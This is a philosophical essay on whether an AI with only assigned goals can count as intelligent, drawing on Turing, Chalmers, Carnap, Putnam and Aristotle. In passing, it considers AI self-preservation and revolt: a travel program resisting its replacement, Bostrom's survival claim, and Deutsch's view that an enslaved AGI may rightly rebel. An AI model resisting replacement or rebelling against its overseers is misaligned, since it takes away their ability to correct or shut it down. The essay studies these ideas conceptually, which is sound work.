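The idea is about as old as the field. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, raises the question "Can machines think?" and drops it within a paragraph. If "machine" and "think" were defined by their normal use, he argues, the question would have to be settled by an opinion poll, which he calls absurd. He asks about a parlour game instead. A man and a woman sit in another room and send typed answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the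 interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

He went on to call the original question too meaningless to deserve discussion. People now make the same complaint about newer terms. Ball reports in *Was the Turing test always meaningless?* that the AI ethicist Shannon Vallor has called AGI a meaningless concept. Even if she is right, people who talk about AGI still expect particular things of machines, and some of those expectations may be false.

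Turing offered his game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", but many writers treat it as a definition of intelligence, and critics like Smith attack it as one. Turing allowed that the game might be unfair to the machine, since a man who tried to pass for a machine would do badly too. The source of a player's goals also makes no difference in the game. Turing gave whoever takes the man's part the task of misleading the interrogator, so a machine that succeeded would be pursuing an assigned goal.

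When we replace one question with another, we risk answering something nobody wanted to know. Someone who worries that machines will turn on their owners learns little from how well the machines pass for a man in typed conversation. We need a way to check whether the new question captures part of the original disagreement.

### Chalmers's test

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2011) calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. The paper opens with a story from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he is never behind it. They agree on where the man and the squirrel are at every moment, so once they separate these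 two meanings of "go round", they have nothing left to argue about.

Asking for definitions is the obvious way to detect such disputes, but people often can't supply them. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish while granting that it has lungs and warm blood. The naturalist Linnaeus held that whales are not fish. The two may agree about whales and differ only in how they use the word "fish", even if neither could say exactly what he means by it.

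Chalmers therefore recommends a method that doesn't depend on definitions. The parties stop using the contested word and look for a part of their dispute that they can state without it and still disagree about. If they can't find one, the dispute was probably verbal. For example, people who disagree about whether a man is a murderer can give up the word and still disagree about whether he held the knife, but people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet usually have no such disagreement left.

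A new sentence counts as part of the old dispute, roughly, if settling it would lead reasonable parties to settle the old dispute the same way, and not just by changing their minds about what the word means. Two astronomers might end their argument over whether Pluto is a planet without learning anything about Pluto itself, by agreeing that their professional society decides what "planet" means.

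When people argue about what something *is*, Chalmers gives each meaning a number. Suppose one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. If we call these freedom-1 and freedom-2, the two people may still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom-2, or they may find that they agree about everything. So a dispute over the same sentence can be verbal between one pair of people and real between another.

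Yudkowsky (2008) gave similar advice in *Taboo Your Words*, named after a party game in which players have to get a partner to say "baseball" without using words like "bat" or "hit". Suppose Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. If they have to avoid the word "sound", Albert says that there are vibrations in the air and Barry says that nobody hears anything, and both are right. A shared word can also hide a disagreement. Yudkowsky guesses that at least half of a group of futurists would say yes if asked whether AI will exist in thirty years, but they may turn out to expect very different things when they have to describe it without words like "computer" or "think".

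Yudkowsky warns against just inventing a new word, and LessWrong's *Rationalist Taboo* also bans synonyms. Both warnings apply to anyone who replaces "intelligent" with Armstrong's "efficient" and thinks that settles the dispute. In one online discussion, some people preferred "really powerful optimization process" to "AI". A critic thought this phrase contained an unstated assumption about how such machines would behave, and suggested calling them "scary AI" and agreeing that scary AI is, by definition, scary.

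### The test applied to the slave-like machine

Let intelligence-1 be skill at reaching given goals, and intelligence-2 be the same skill plus self-chosen final goals. To keep things simple, let a slave-like machine be one that has only assigned final goals. (Obedience and a lack of self-regard would need tests of their own.) From here on nobody may say "intelligent", "smart" or "mindless", and the numbered terms are only abbreviations. The main claims then look like this:

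| With the word | Without it | Who would deny it |
|---|---|---|
| A slave-like machine is not intelligent. | A machine with only assigned final goals does not have both skill and self-chosen final goals. | Nobody |
| A slave-like machine could be extremely intelligent. | A machine with only assigned final goals could be extremely good at reaching them. | Deutsch, if the goals are varied enough |
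| A slave-like machine could never have general intelligence. | A machine with only assigned final goals could never handle as many kinds of problem as a person can. | Bostrom and Armstrong |
| A truly intelligent machine would look after itself. | A skilled machine with self-chosen final goals would value its own survival for its own sake. | Bostrom |

Smith's conclusion that a slave-like system is not intelligent becomes the statement that it lacks intelligence-2, which is true by definition. Bostrom can accept that without changing any of his views, and Smith already grants that the machine might have a great deal of intelligence-1. So although the two men appeared to contradict each other, they don't disagree on this point.

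Suppose experiments showed that a machine with a fixed final goal could do everything people can do, including inventing new explanations in science. That would disprove Deutsch's claim that such a machine could not have all the ideas it needed. He could still refuse to call it an AGI, because he defines an AGI partly by its ability to seek better goals. Smith would not have to change his view, because he doesn't judge intelligence by performance.

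Without the word "intelligent", Smith's prediction that the machine will revolt depends on which final goals it would choose. If it decided to devote itself to nursing, it might never revolt, or might do so only if the hospital cut staff.

### What remains

Three questions survive the test:

1. Does wide ability need self-chosen final goals?
2. Does pursuing goals produce self-interest?
3. Is it wrong to make such a servant?

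"Wide ability" is vague, so anyone who wants to test the claim about it has to replace it with a list of tasks, such as running a hospital, finding a new antibiotic and settling a strike. People who think wide ability needs self-chosen goals should expect machines with assigned goals to get stuck somewhere on the list, and equally well-equipped machines that can revise their final goals to get further. Their opponents should expect no such gap. The two sides disagree about what will happen, as people might disagree about whether Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock, which is Yudkowsky's example of a dispute that continues after people stop using a particular word.

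"Self-interest" also needs restating, because a machine with self-regard and a machine with only an instrumental reason to survive can look the same from outside. To tell them apart, we could look for cases where survival doesn't help with the goal. Suppose a travel program backs itself up, and its owner then buys a better program that will find cheaper trips for the same customers. If the old program cares only about cheap trips, it has no reason to resist its replacement. If it resists anyway, either it values something about itself or its goal was narrower than its owner thought. For instance, it may want *its own* bookings to be cheap.

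The question about wrongdoing is different, because two people could agree about everything the machine does and where its goals came from, and still disagree about whether anyone should have made it. Smith's moral complaint about people who love AI only as a slave raises this question. People could disagree about whether it is degrading to own a willing servant, however clever the servant is.

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A machine with assigned goals might be good at everything on the list and also fight to survive. Or it might be just as capable and let anyone switch it off, which would remove one danger without showing that it was right to build it.

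### Two arguments about machines that aren't "truly" intelligent

A contributor to an online forum describes a conversation he has had several times. Someone tells him that a smart AI would surely be able to tell right from wrong, since humans can. He asks them to forget the word "intelligence" and imagine the paperclip maximizer, a machine that goes through every possible action and takes whichever leads to the most paperclips. They object that such a machine would not be truly intelligent. He replies that it hardly matters what we call it if somebody can build it. The other person then concedes that the machine, though not intelligent, could be very dangerous because it is so efficient.

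Neither side gives up anything by conceding this, because the machine does the same things whatever they call it. But the objector may have conceded another point too quickly. The story assumes that a machine could go through all its possible actions and foresee what each would lead to, and Heylighen thinks any machine that tried this would be overwhelmed. Another participant in the same discussion noted that programs that improve the shape of a wing do so by running huge numbers of trials in a simulator. A machine that pursued a result in the real world would first need a good enough model of the world. The objector could have doubted that anyone can build such a machine, which is a claim about ability, but objected to a word instead.

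In *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, an independent researcher finds a similar confusion in a podcast debate between the two computer scientists. The motion was that the quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks of our time. Russell supported it, arguing that powerful systems could pursue harmful goals as well as beneficial ones and that good goals are very hard to specify in advance. Mitchell opposed it. According to the researcher, she said that a machine that used all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be a mistake to credit it with superhuman intelligence.

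The researcher thinks that Russell used "intelligent" for the ability to steer the future towards many different goals, and Mitchell for something closer to being friendly or helpful. The researcher usually follows Russell's usage but suspects that Mitchell's may be nearer to ordinary English. People might hesitate to call a company intelligent if it pursued a short-sighted goal rigidly and very effectively, yet they readily use the word for a dog or a horse that is responsive to its owner. Russell and Mitchell could have set the word aside and debated whether machines that are intelligent in Russell's sense but not in Mitchell's would endanger humanity.

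That would have been a better debate, but the researcher goes too far in doubting that they had any real disagreement. Mitchell's point about common sense can be read as a claim about ability. A machine needs to know a great deal about people to overcome their resistance, and she could argue that anything with that knowledge would also understand what they meant by their instructions. A commenter on the post accepts this much, but suspects her of assuming that the machine would then correct its own goals to match. The commenter points out that people often discover their parents wanted them to want something else, and carry on wanting what they want. In Chalmers's terms, the debate was probably partly verbal.

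Mitchell's "truly intelligent" machine is also unlike Smith's. Hers would make an excellent servant, because it does what people really mean when they give it incomplete instructions, while his refuses to serve. If they agreed that today's machines are not truly intelligent, they would be agreeing on very little.

### "But which one is really intelligence?"

Chalmers expects some people to accept everything so far and still insist on asking whether intelligence is *really* intelligence-1 or intelligence-2. Linguists can investigate this if it is a question about how a community uses the word, and psychologists can if it is about the concept people have in mind when they use it. But once we know what machines with each property can do, what they want and how people ought to treat them, he doesn't see what else about the machines could depend on the answer, and caring about it for its own sake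 would be a kind of fetishism.

That seems too quick for anyone who thinks intelligence, like water, has a nature to be discovered. They could say they want to know what intelligence is, however people use the word. Chalmers discusses philosophers who say this about knowledge and meaning, and he thinks they could make their point better by naming the explanatory role they care about and asking what fills it. For intelligence, the role might be to explain how people came to cure diseases and land on the moon when no other animal did. Learning that people could do so only because they choose their final goals would be the kind of discovery that someone who holds this view hopes for. It would also answer the question about wide ability, so they lose nothing by giving up the word "intelligence".

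### When the words run out

The test can also fail, because some concepts may be too basic to restate. Suppose two people disagree about whether mice are conscious. If they can't say "conscious", they will say that mice do or don't have experiences, or that there is or isn't something it is like to be a mouse, which is much the same claim. When they run out of ways to rephrase it, Chalmers thinks they have reached a bedrock concept, not that they had nothing to disagree about. Nobody can clarify a dispute about a bedrock concept in more basic terms. He suggests that the moral "ought" is another such concept. Philosophers disagree about which concepts are bedrock, and Daniel Dennett holds that once we know what a creature can discriminate and report, the further question of whether it is conscious is empty.

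"Intelligent" doesn't seem to be a bedrock word. If two people agreed about everything a machine can do, where its goals came from, whether it feels anything and how they ought to treat it, they could hardly have a real disagreement about whether it was intelligent. Chalmers says the same about "car". But a dispute about intelligence can depend on a bedrock concept. Boden, for example, thinks a computer's goals are empty of feeling. Someone who made feeling part of intelligence would have a real disagreement with Bostrom, but it would be about consciousness, and it might not affect what either of them expected the machine to do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues sketch an alternative in which intelligence includes judging which goals are worth pursuing. On that definition, people who stopped using the word would still disagree about what is worth pursuing.

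Neither view is about intelligence-1 or intelligence-2, so those two labels don't cover everything people have meant by "intelligence". Anyone who runs the test has to ask the other person what they mean, and may have to wait for an answer. Someone who can't explain their meaning in other words hasn't thereby lost the argument, just as a person can argue that tomatoes are red without being able to describe red except in colour words.

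### Arguing about how to use the word

Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that it seems right to declare a dispute over if it is merely verbal. Yet people often keep arguing about "intelligent" after someone points out its two meanings. They may be stubborn, or they may want something that the test leaves out.

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, describe two cooks, Oscar and Callie, who have tasted the same chili. Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and there may be no settled fact about how hot a chili has to be to count as spicy. But the choice of word matters in a kitchen, because once everyone calls a dish spicy, it is hard to justify adding more spice. Oscar and Callie are arguing about where to draw the line, each by using the word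 in the way they prefer. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which people seem to be talking about a thing but are tacitly arguing about how they ought to use a word for it. They suggest that the same happens when people who know everything about the racehorse Secretariat's speed and victories argue about whether he was an athlete.

A verbal dispute can still matter if decisions depend on the word, as they can with "intelligent" and "spicy". Suppose a law required a licence for any machine of superhuman intelligence. The maker of a very capable machine with assigned goals would favour Smith's definition because it would exempt his product, while the neighbours would prefer Bostrom's. They could all agree about what the machine does and still have good reason to care which definition the court chose. Chalmers accepts this. He thinks that what a word ought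 to mean can be a substantive question, and he sees the argument about Pluto as one about whether "planet" should include it, given the word's role in science and culture.

It is less certain how much of the quarrel about machines is negotiation of this kind. *Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations* objects that Plunkett and Sundell have to suppose that competent speakers are massively blind to what they are saying, and argues that people can convey a view about a word in this way only if they know they are using it differently. That gives some reason to doubt that the forum contributor's opponents were negotiating over the word, since they presumably thought they were talking about the machine until he asked them to forget the word. There is less reason to doubt it of Smith, who claims in his title to have the one *true* test of intelligence and plainly wants his readers to stop calling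 obedient machines intelligent.

In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Marques argues that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. The dispute about servants seems to support her view, because Smith could agree to call the perfect servant intelligent and still think that nobody should want one.

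## When one definition is better than another

People sometimes have good reasons to change what a word means, so even if the dispute about machines is partly about how to use "intelligent", one definition may be better than another. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted to replace the everyday idea of probability with an exact one, and in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he first set out what a good replacement, or explication, has to achieve. Wang applies Carnap's tests to intelligence in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

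### Carnap's four tests

An explication should be similar enough to the old concept that people can use it in most cases where they used the old one. It should be exact enough to settle whether it applies. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that it lets people state many general truths. And it should be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

Carnap's example was the word "fish". People once used it for almost anything that lived in the sea, including whales. Zoologists replaced this with a narrower concept that leaves whales out. The new concept was less similar to the old one, but it was more fruitful. The animals it covered had far more in common, so learning that something was a fish told zoologists much more about it. Ishmael in *Moby-Dick* may know as much about whales as Linnaeus did, but his concept of a fish, which includes them, is worse for zoology. A concept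 can also become less fruitful as knowledge grows. Biologists have since learned that a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon, so those who classify animals by descent now have little use for "fish" in either sense.

The four tests can conflict, and Wang thinks choosing a definition amounts to comparing weighted sums of the scores, with each researcher setting the weights subjectively. The choice is still not entirely subjective, because a definition that scores worse on all four tests is worse whatever the weights.

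### Strawson's objection

P. F. Strawson thought that explication often misses the point. People ask philosophical questions because an everyday concept puzzles them, and giving them a different concept changes the subject. He compared this to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocket knife, useful for many jobs, but that cutting very thin slices for a microscope requires a special instrument.

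They can both be right, about different people. A laboratory that wants to compare learning programs needs a way to measure them, and Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence is a reasonable attempt at one. Someone else may feel that a brilliant machine must be missing something if it never asks what its work is for, and a score of 0.36 doesn't address that concern. It is a mistake to treat a result about the new concept as a result about intelligence in the ordinary sense. A servant could score highly on Legg and Hutter's formula and still be missing something. Smith's definition can lead to the reverse mistake, where people conclude that a servant is missing something because it doesn't meet the definition.

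### Intelligence as a discovered kind

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that the meanings of some words depend less on anyone's choice than this. People use "water" or "gold" for whatever has the same nature as certain samples, even if they don't yet know what that nature is. Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. Visitors from Earth would call it water at first, but after analysing it they would say they had been wrong. Putnam thought a visitor in 1750 would have been equally wrong, although no chemist at the time could have told the difference.

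The philosopher Tim Maudlin takes a similar view of intelligence in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He says we start from what we do in certain cases, and call others intelligent when we have reason to think they are doing something suitably similar, not merely producing the same results. A glance is usually enough to tell that the fruit in a grocery store grew on a plant, but it wouldn't be if many people were making imitation fruit.

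Maudlin's view leaves open whether the nature of intelligence includes choosing one's own final goals. He admits that nobody understands how people do what they do, and the samples don't help much, since nearly every clever creature people met before computers had needs of its own. If all the water on Earth had contained salt, chemists could have found out whether salt was part of what water is only by removing it and examining what was left. Capable machines with assigned goals are the closest thing we have to that experiment for intelligence.

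Intelligence may also have no single nature. Jade turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and intelligence may be even less unified. Psychologists do have some evidence of unity, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They attribute this to a general factor, *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes it as surprising that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to this work.

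Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that it would help much with machines. They argue that skill at IQ-test puzzles at best correlates with some wider capacity in one species, humans. Language models can already beat the average person on such tests, but this doesn't show that they have a human range of abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also question whether general intelligence is real even in people. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, but it is unclear why this skill should be grouped with solving word puzzles. Similarly, the blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities".

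For now, the comparison with water is more a research programme than a result. Suppose researchers did discover that intelligence has a single nature, and that this nature includes self-chosen goals. A machine with only assigned goals would then not be intelligent, just as XYZ is not water. But it might still do what an intelligent machine does, as XYZ still quenches thirst on Putnam's planet.

### Two definitions compared

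Carnap's tests are easier to apply than Putnam's because they don't require finding a hidden nature first. They can be applied to the two definitions of intelligence at the centre of the dispute: skill at reaching given goals, and that same skill plus self-chosen final goals.

Neither definition matches ordinary usage perfectly. The skill definition counts a sheepdog as intelligent, as people do, but it also counts a pocket calculator as slightly intelligent, which most people would not. Wang observes that many people associate "intelligent" with "creative", "autonomous" and "flexible", which counts in favour of the definition that requires self-chosen goals. However, that definition excludes the sheepdog, because its urge to herd came from breeders.

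Requiring self-chosen goals may also exclude most people. Nobody decided to want food or company, and few parents chose to care whether their children live. Wang thinks a definition of intelligence is unacceptable if it doesn't apply to an average human being, however good it is in other ways. We could loosen "self-chosen" to mean that the agent can revise the goal, as Deutsch requires, or that the goal serves the agent's own life, as Bruiger requires. But these readings give different results even for bacteria, which meet Bruiger's condition but not Deutsch's.

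The added similarity therefore makes the definition less exact. The skill definition has a formula, though the formula depends on the choice of reference machine. Nobody has such a formula for deciding whether a goal is one's own. Suppose developers train a machine to protect rivers, and it later considers other aims and decides to keep this one. It isn't clear whether the goal now counts as self-chosen, or what a tester would measure to find out.

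Simplicity is the easiest test to apply. One definition adds a condition to the other, so it can't be the simpler of the two.

The remaining criterion is fruitfulness. Someone who thinks the definition of intelligence should require self-chosen goals can argue that zoologists were right to accept a more complicated concept of fish, because it told them much more about the animals. Requiring self-chosen goals would be worth the added complexity if it told us much more about minds.

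### Fruitfulness depends on facts

Whether a definition of intelligence should require the ability to revise final goals depends on whether that ability goes along with others. In a hypothetical test, researchers collect 100 machines that do equally well on familiar tasks, of which 50 can revise their final goals and 50 cannot. They then give every machine the same unforeseen problems and count how many in each group cope.

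| | Revisable goals | Fixed goals |
|---|---|---|
| World A | 45 of 50 cope | 10 of 50 cope |
| World B | 28 of 50 cope | 27 of 50 cope |

In world A, it would make sense to reserve "intelligent" for skilled machines that can revise their goals. Someone told that a machine was intelligent could then expect it to cope with surprises nine times out of ten, while a skilled machine that couldn't revise its goals would cope only one time in five. In world B, adding this condition to the definition would hardly help anyone predict how well a machine copes with surprises.

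The definition is the same in both worlds, so studying it can't show which one we live in. People who adopt it and conclude that fixed-goal machines will be helpless in an emergency have assumed that we live in world A. Even in world A, ten fixed-goal machines cope. The difference might also have another cause. For example, developers might have given revisable goals only to machines that were already better at handling surprises. To rule this out, researchers would have to vary the goals and keep everything else about the machines the same.

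A definition can summarise evidence, but it can't replace it. Doctors define tuberculosis as infection with a particular kind of bacterium. This is an excellent definition because it sums up what Robert Koch and others learned about the disease from 1882 onwards. A doctor who adopted it in 1850 would have been making a lucky guess, and she would still have needed a microscope to show that her patients had the bacterium.

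A concept can also be fruitful for one purpose but not for another. In world B, knowing whether a machine chose its own goals would not help us predict how it handles surprises, but might matter a great deal to whether we may blame it for what it does. That would be a good reason to have a word for self-chosen goals, but "intelligence" would be a poor choice because people would expect it to describe ability.

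### What recent definitions require

Wang's own definition is "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Under this definition, an intelligent system has limited processing power, has to respond in time, and must be open to tasks nobody prepared it for, which it handles by using its past experience. Wang treats a fixed ability as the opposite of intelligence, so a program that follows a predetermined procedure is not intelligent, even if it follows the procedure perfectly.

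Wang's definition requires adaptation, but not self-regard or self-chosen goals. He argues that a working definition should guide people who build AI, and he wants his to distinguish adapting from following a fixed procedure. If anything, his openness condition suits a servant, because it allows no restriction on what people can ask the system to do. The goals in NARS, a reasoning system he designed, come mostly from experience and can be revised. That might satisfy Deutsch, but Wang's definition doesn't require it.

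Wang praises Legg and Hutter's definition for its exactness and simplicity but doubts its similarity and fruitfulness. Legg and Hutter argued that people don't normally judge intelligence by the resources it uses. Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has at least an implicit time limit. He adds that people don't usually call it intelligent to go through every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does.

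*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role in his definition, because that would bring it closer to how people talk about animals and human experts. The change would not add any condition about whose goals the tasks serve. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Rapaport (2020) complains that Wang set out to define AI as a field of research but offered only a theory of what intelligence is. The complaint also applies to the argument about servants. Someone who says that intelligence requires self-chosen goals may be offering a theory about how minds work, which needs evidence even if it is presented as a definition.

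Wang himself comes close to settling a factual question by definition. He says that if intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, machines may well become more intelligent than people, because they can solve more and more problems. But he believes intelligence consists in following certain principles. On that definition, a machine that follows them has the same intelligence we have, and "superintelligence" is impossible. He says anything that worked on principles beyond our comprehension would be better called an artificial god. Yet he accepts that machines following the same principles as us may be more powerful than us at solving certain problems, so his definition doesn't resolve any worry about them.

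*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from tests of people instead. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this exact, it uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on a century of test results, and gives ten broad abilities 10% each. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, but neither got any credit for storing new long-term memories.

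Nothing on their list of abilities concerns choosing final goals or valuing oneself. Planning, for instance, means devising a series of actions "to achieve a specific goal", whoever set it. One item requires the AI to connect rules, preferences and corrections with the right context and keep applying them without a reminder, as a good servant would. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says the structure of the tests implies that AGI in this sense needs no autonomous agency, but criticises the definition for not stating whether performing when prompted is enough.

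The reason for leaving out self-chosen goals is that tests of human intelligence don't measure them. Wang's paper contains a good reason not to read much into this. Psychologists developed their concept of intelligence mainly to study differences between people, so they took for granted whatever all people share. Everyone who takes an intelligence test has goals of their own, and a tester can't rank people by something they all have. The omission is therefore not evidence for or against the idea that a mind could manage equally well without such goals.

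The equal weights are also open to question. If the three areas where GPT-5 did best (knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing) counted double, its score would rise from 57% to 66%. If the three kinds of memory counted double instead, it would fall to 50%. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think every overall score has this problem, because for any plausible set of weights, another about equally plausible set gives a very different result. Hendrycks and colleagues can at least reply that a machine with full marks in every area scores 100% under any weights, so the choice of weights affects how close a machine is to AGI but not whether it has reached it.

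Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* commentary in February 2026 that current language models already have general intelligence. Johnson, who wrote their university's account of the commentary, explains that they judge machines by performance, as we judge other people, building up evidence from conversation, expert-level problems and creative work. They also respond to the objection that the models lack autonomy. As a commenter on Daily Nous quotes them, they grant that the models don't form independent goals or start anything unprompted, but hold that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when somebody asks. They reject, too, the objection that the models have no sense of self. A sense of self isn't the same as self-regard, but it's hard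 to see how they could require self-regard for intelligence without also requiring a sense of self.

The oracle is a good argument from similarity, because people probably would call such a thing intelligent. But the commenter, Will Conner, finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. He is right that the oracle doesn't refute this, because imagining an oracle doesn't tell us whether anyone could build one without this ability. However, the new goals he describes could all be instrumental. If a travel program finds the airport closed and tries to book a ferry instead, it has formed a new goal in an unfamiliar situation, but its final goal is still the one its user gave it.

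The commentary begins with a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Deciding what to do with one's retirement is arguably a cognitive task, and it involves choosing goals. Whether the definition requires self-chosen goals may therefore depend on which tasks "almost all" leaves out. Another commenter, Daniel Story, raises a similar problem when he points out that Chen and colleagues first define general intelligence by what humans can do, and then call it anthropocentric bias to expect a machine to have human motor skills.

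Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer the question about goals most directly. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They say that an AI's goals are "imposed by its makers", and that this is partly why it is the strangest intelligence we have met, stranger than an octopus, which at least has to find food and a mate. So they count a machine with assigned goals as intelligent, and they don't require self-regard. They argue that intelligence takes many forms, and that insisting on the human pattern favours what our own species is good at. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle makes an error no person would, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

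They also warn that machines may be intelligent without having the properties that accompany intelligence in people, such as sentience. The same caution applies to self-chosen goals. In humans, wide ability and self-chosen goals nearly always occur together, which may be why a definition that joins them seems so natural. But this correlation, like the one between IQ test scores and other abilities, is within one species and may not hold for machines.

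Kugele and Franklin (2020), in *General Intelligence Requires Autonomous, Cognitive, Intentional Agents*, argue that generally intelligent systems, natural or artificial, will be able to pursue "their own agendas". The word "requires" in the title suggests a claim about definition, but the paper's opening sentence says only that such systems will "likely" have this ability. The weaker wording is better because a generally intelligent machine without this ability could prove it wrong. Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, question whether great intelligence brings even general agency, the capacity to act in many different contexts.

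## What the comparison with slavery adds

Unlike most researchers who define intelligence, Smith mentions slaves. The comparison is as old as the word "robot". As the philosopher Stephen Petersen points out in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), Karel Čapek took the word from the Czech *robota*, meaning drudgery or forced labour, for a play in which artificial workers rebel. People have claimed that human slaves had little or no mind, and the comparison can make a similar claim about a perfect servant seem obvious.

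### Aristotle's natural slaves

In *Politics*, Aristotle responds to people who thought slavery unjust because only law, not nature, separates slaves from the free. He defines a natural slave as a human being who by nature belongs to someone else. He says such a person can follow reason in others but has none of his own. Later in Book I he adds that the slave has no deliberative faculty, meaning no ability to work out what to do. Aristotle argues that such people are better off with a master, just as tame animals are better off under human rule, and concludes that slavery is "both expedient and right" for them.

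Even if someone who could not deliberate would be better off with a master, the definition doesn't show that any such person exists. It gives even less reason to think that the people Greeks owned were like that, since armies had captured many of them and traders had sold others. Aristotle partly admits the problem. He accepts that some people are slaves only by law. He also says that nature often gives slaves the bodies of free men, and that the beauty of a soul, unlike that of a body, is hidden. So he was sure that natural slaves existed but had no reliable way to identify them.

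He also describes how other Greeks thought it absurd that a nobleman could become a slave because an enemy had captured and sold him. They therefore said that only people who deserved to be slaves were slaves, and kept the word for foreigners. By their definition, the captured nobleman was not really a slave, even if he did a slave's work.

Aristotle's remarks about work fit his definition badly. He calls the slave a living tool, and says masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, "obeying or anticipating the will of others". But anticipating what another person will want takes some thought. He also mentions that rich men leave their households to stewards to make time for philosophy. Stewards were often slaves, and running a large household requires deliberating about stores, repairs and staff.

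Aristotle used a supposed lack of intelligence to justify slavery. Smith instead infers a lack of intelligence from slavery, and human history contains plenty of counterexamples to that as well.

### Slaves with goals of their own

Epictetus and Frederick Douglass were clearly intelligent before they were free. Epictetus studied philosophy while he was a slave in Rome, and he became one of the most influential Stoics after gaining his freedom. Douglass's master in Baltimore forbade anyone to teach him to read, so Douglass gave bread to poor white boys in return for lessons.

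A defender of Smith can reply that these men had goals of their own, which their owners suppressed, whereas a machine with only assigned goals never had any others. This is fair, but the defender has then conceded that being a slave has no bearing on intelligence. Douglass had the same mind whether or not the law treated him as property. The defender's case now depends entirely on whether the machine has final goals of its own, which was already the first line of Smith's argument, so the word "slave" adds nothing.

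The machine in this reply would also not be a slave on Petersen's account, which requires that a slave be forced to work against their will. A machine that wants only what its makers gave it to want has no contrary will. To be a slave in this sense, it would have to want something else, which is close to what Smith requires of an intelligent being. Deutsch is more consistent, because he holds that an enslaved AGI would be entitled to rebel, and his AGI is by definition able to form other wishes. Some philosophers use "slave" more broadly than Petersen does, to include a person designed to be content with serving.

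### Keeping the praise and changing the meaning

In 1938 the philosopher Charles Stevenson coined the term "persuasive definition" for a definition that changes what a familiar word describes but keeps its power to praise or blame. Aberdein (1998), in *Persuasive Definition*, quotes an example from an Aldous Huxley novel, in which a character mocks the brewers' trade papers for praising "true temperance". Temperance ordinarily means refusing to drink, but this "true temperance" means a bottle of claret with each meal and three double whiskies after dinner.

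Stevenson thought that moral judgements express attitudes instead of describing facts, but his point about definitions doesn't depend on that theory. As Oya explains in *Presentación. Las definiciones persuasivas según Charles L. Stevenson* (2021), it requires only that the praise or blame attached to a word can remain when what the word describes changes.

"Truly intelligent" seems to work this way in Smith's post. "Intelligent" is a compliment, and most readers who admire a machine for its intelligence are thinking of the problems it can solve. Smith changes the word's meaning to a readiness to revolt, and then expects readers to stop admiring a machine that can still solve the same problems. The effect disappears if we use a less flattering word. "A mindless digital slave is not self-directed" may well be true, but it wouldn't make anyone think less of their software.

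A persuasive definition can be fair. In Aberdein's example, Gandhi supposedly defined victory as an outcome in which the defeated do not hate the victor. Few people would feel cheated by that, because they can see what he is doing and roughly how he would defend it. Aberdein's test is whether the speaker makes clear which theory the new meaning comes from and can justify it. If an argument depends on the definition, the speaker should also explain why the new meaning belongs to the old word instead of a new one.

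Deutsch does fairly well on this test, since he says he is reserving the word "thinking" and has a theory of knowledge to explain why. Smith does worse, since he tells readers what he means but doesn't explain why a readiness to revolt should be called "intelligence" rather than "independence".

The same test should apply to the definition of intelligence as skill. *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, from the French research laboratory ICAR, criticises Stevenson for applying his idea to only one side of an argument. In his example, one person says that a mutual friend lacks culture because he is poorly educated and makes few literary references. The other replies that the friend is imaginative and original, and so has a deeper culture than many educated people. Stevenson treats only the second speaker's definition as persuasive. But the first speaker's definition also determines whether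 the friend counts as cultured, and it seems neutral mainly because it is traditional.

Bostrom passes this test easily, because he says he is using "intelligence" in a narrow sense, and examples such as his sand-counting machine discourage readers from admiring whatever is intelligent in that sense.

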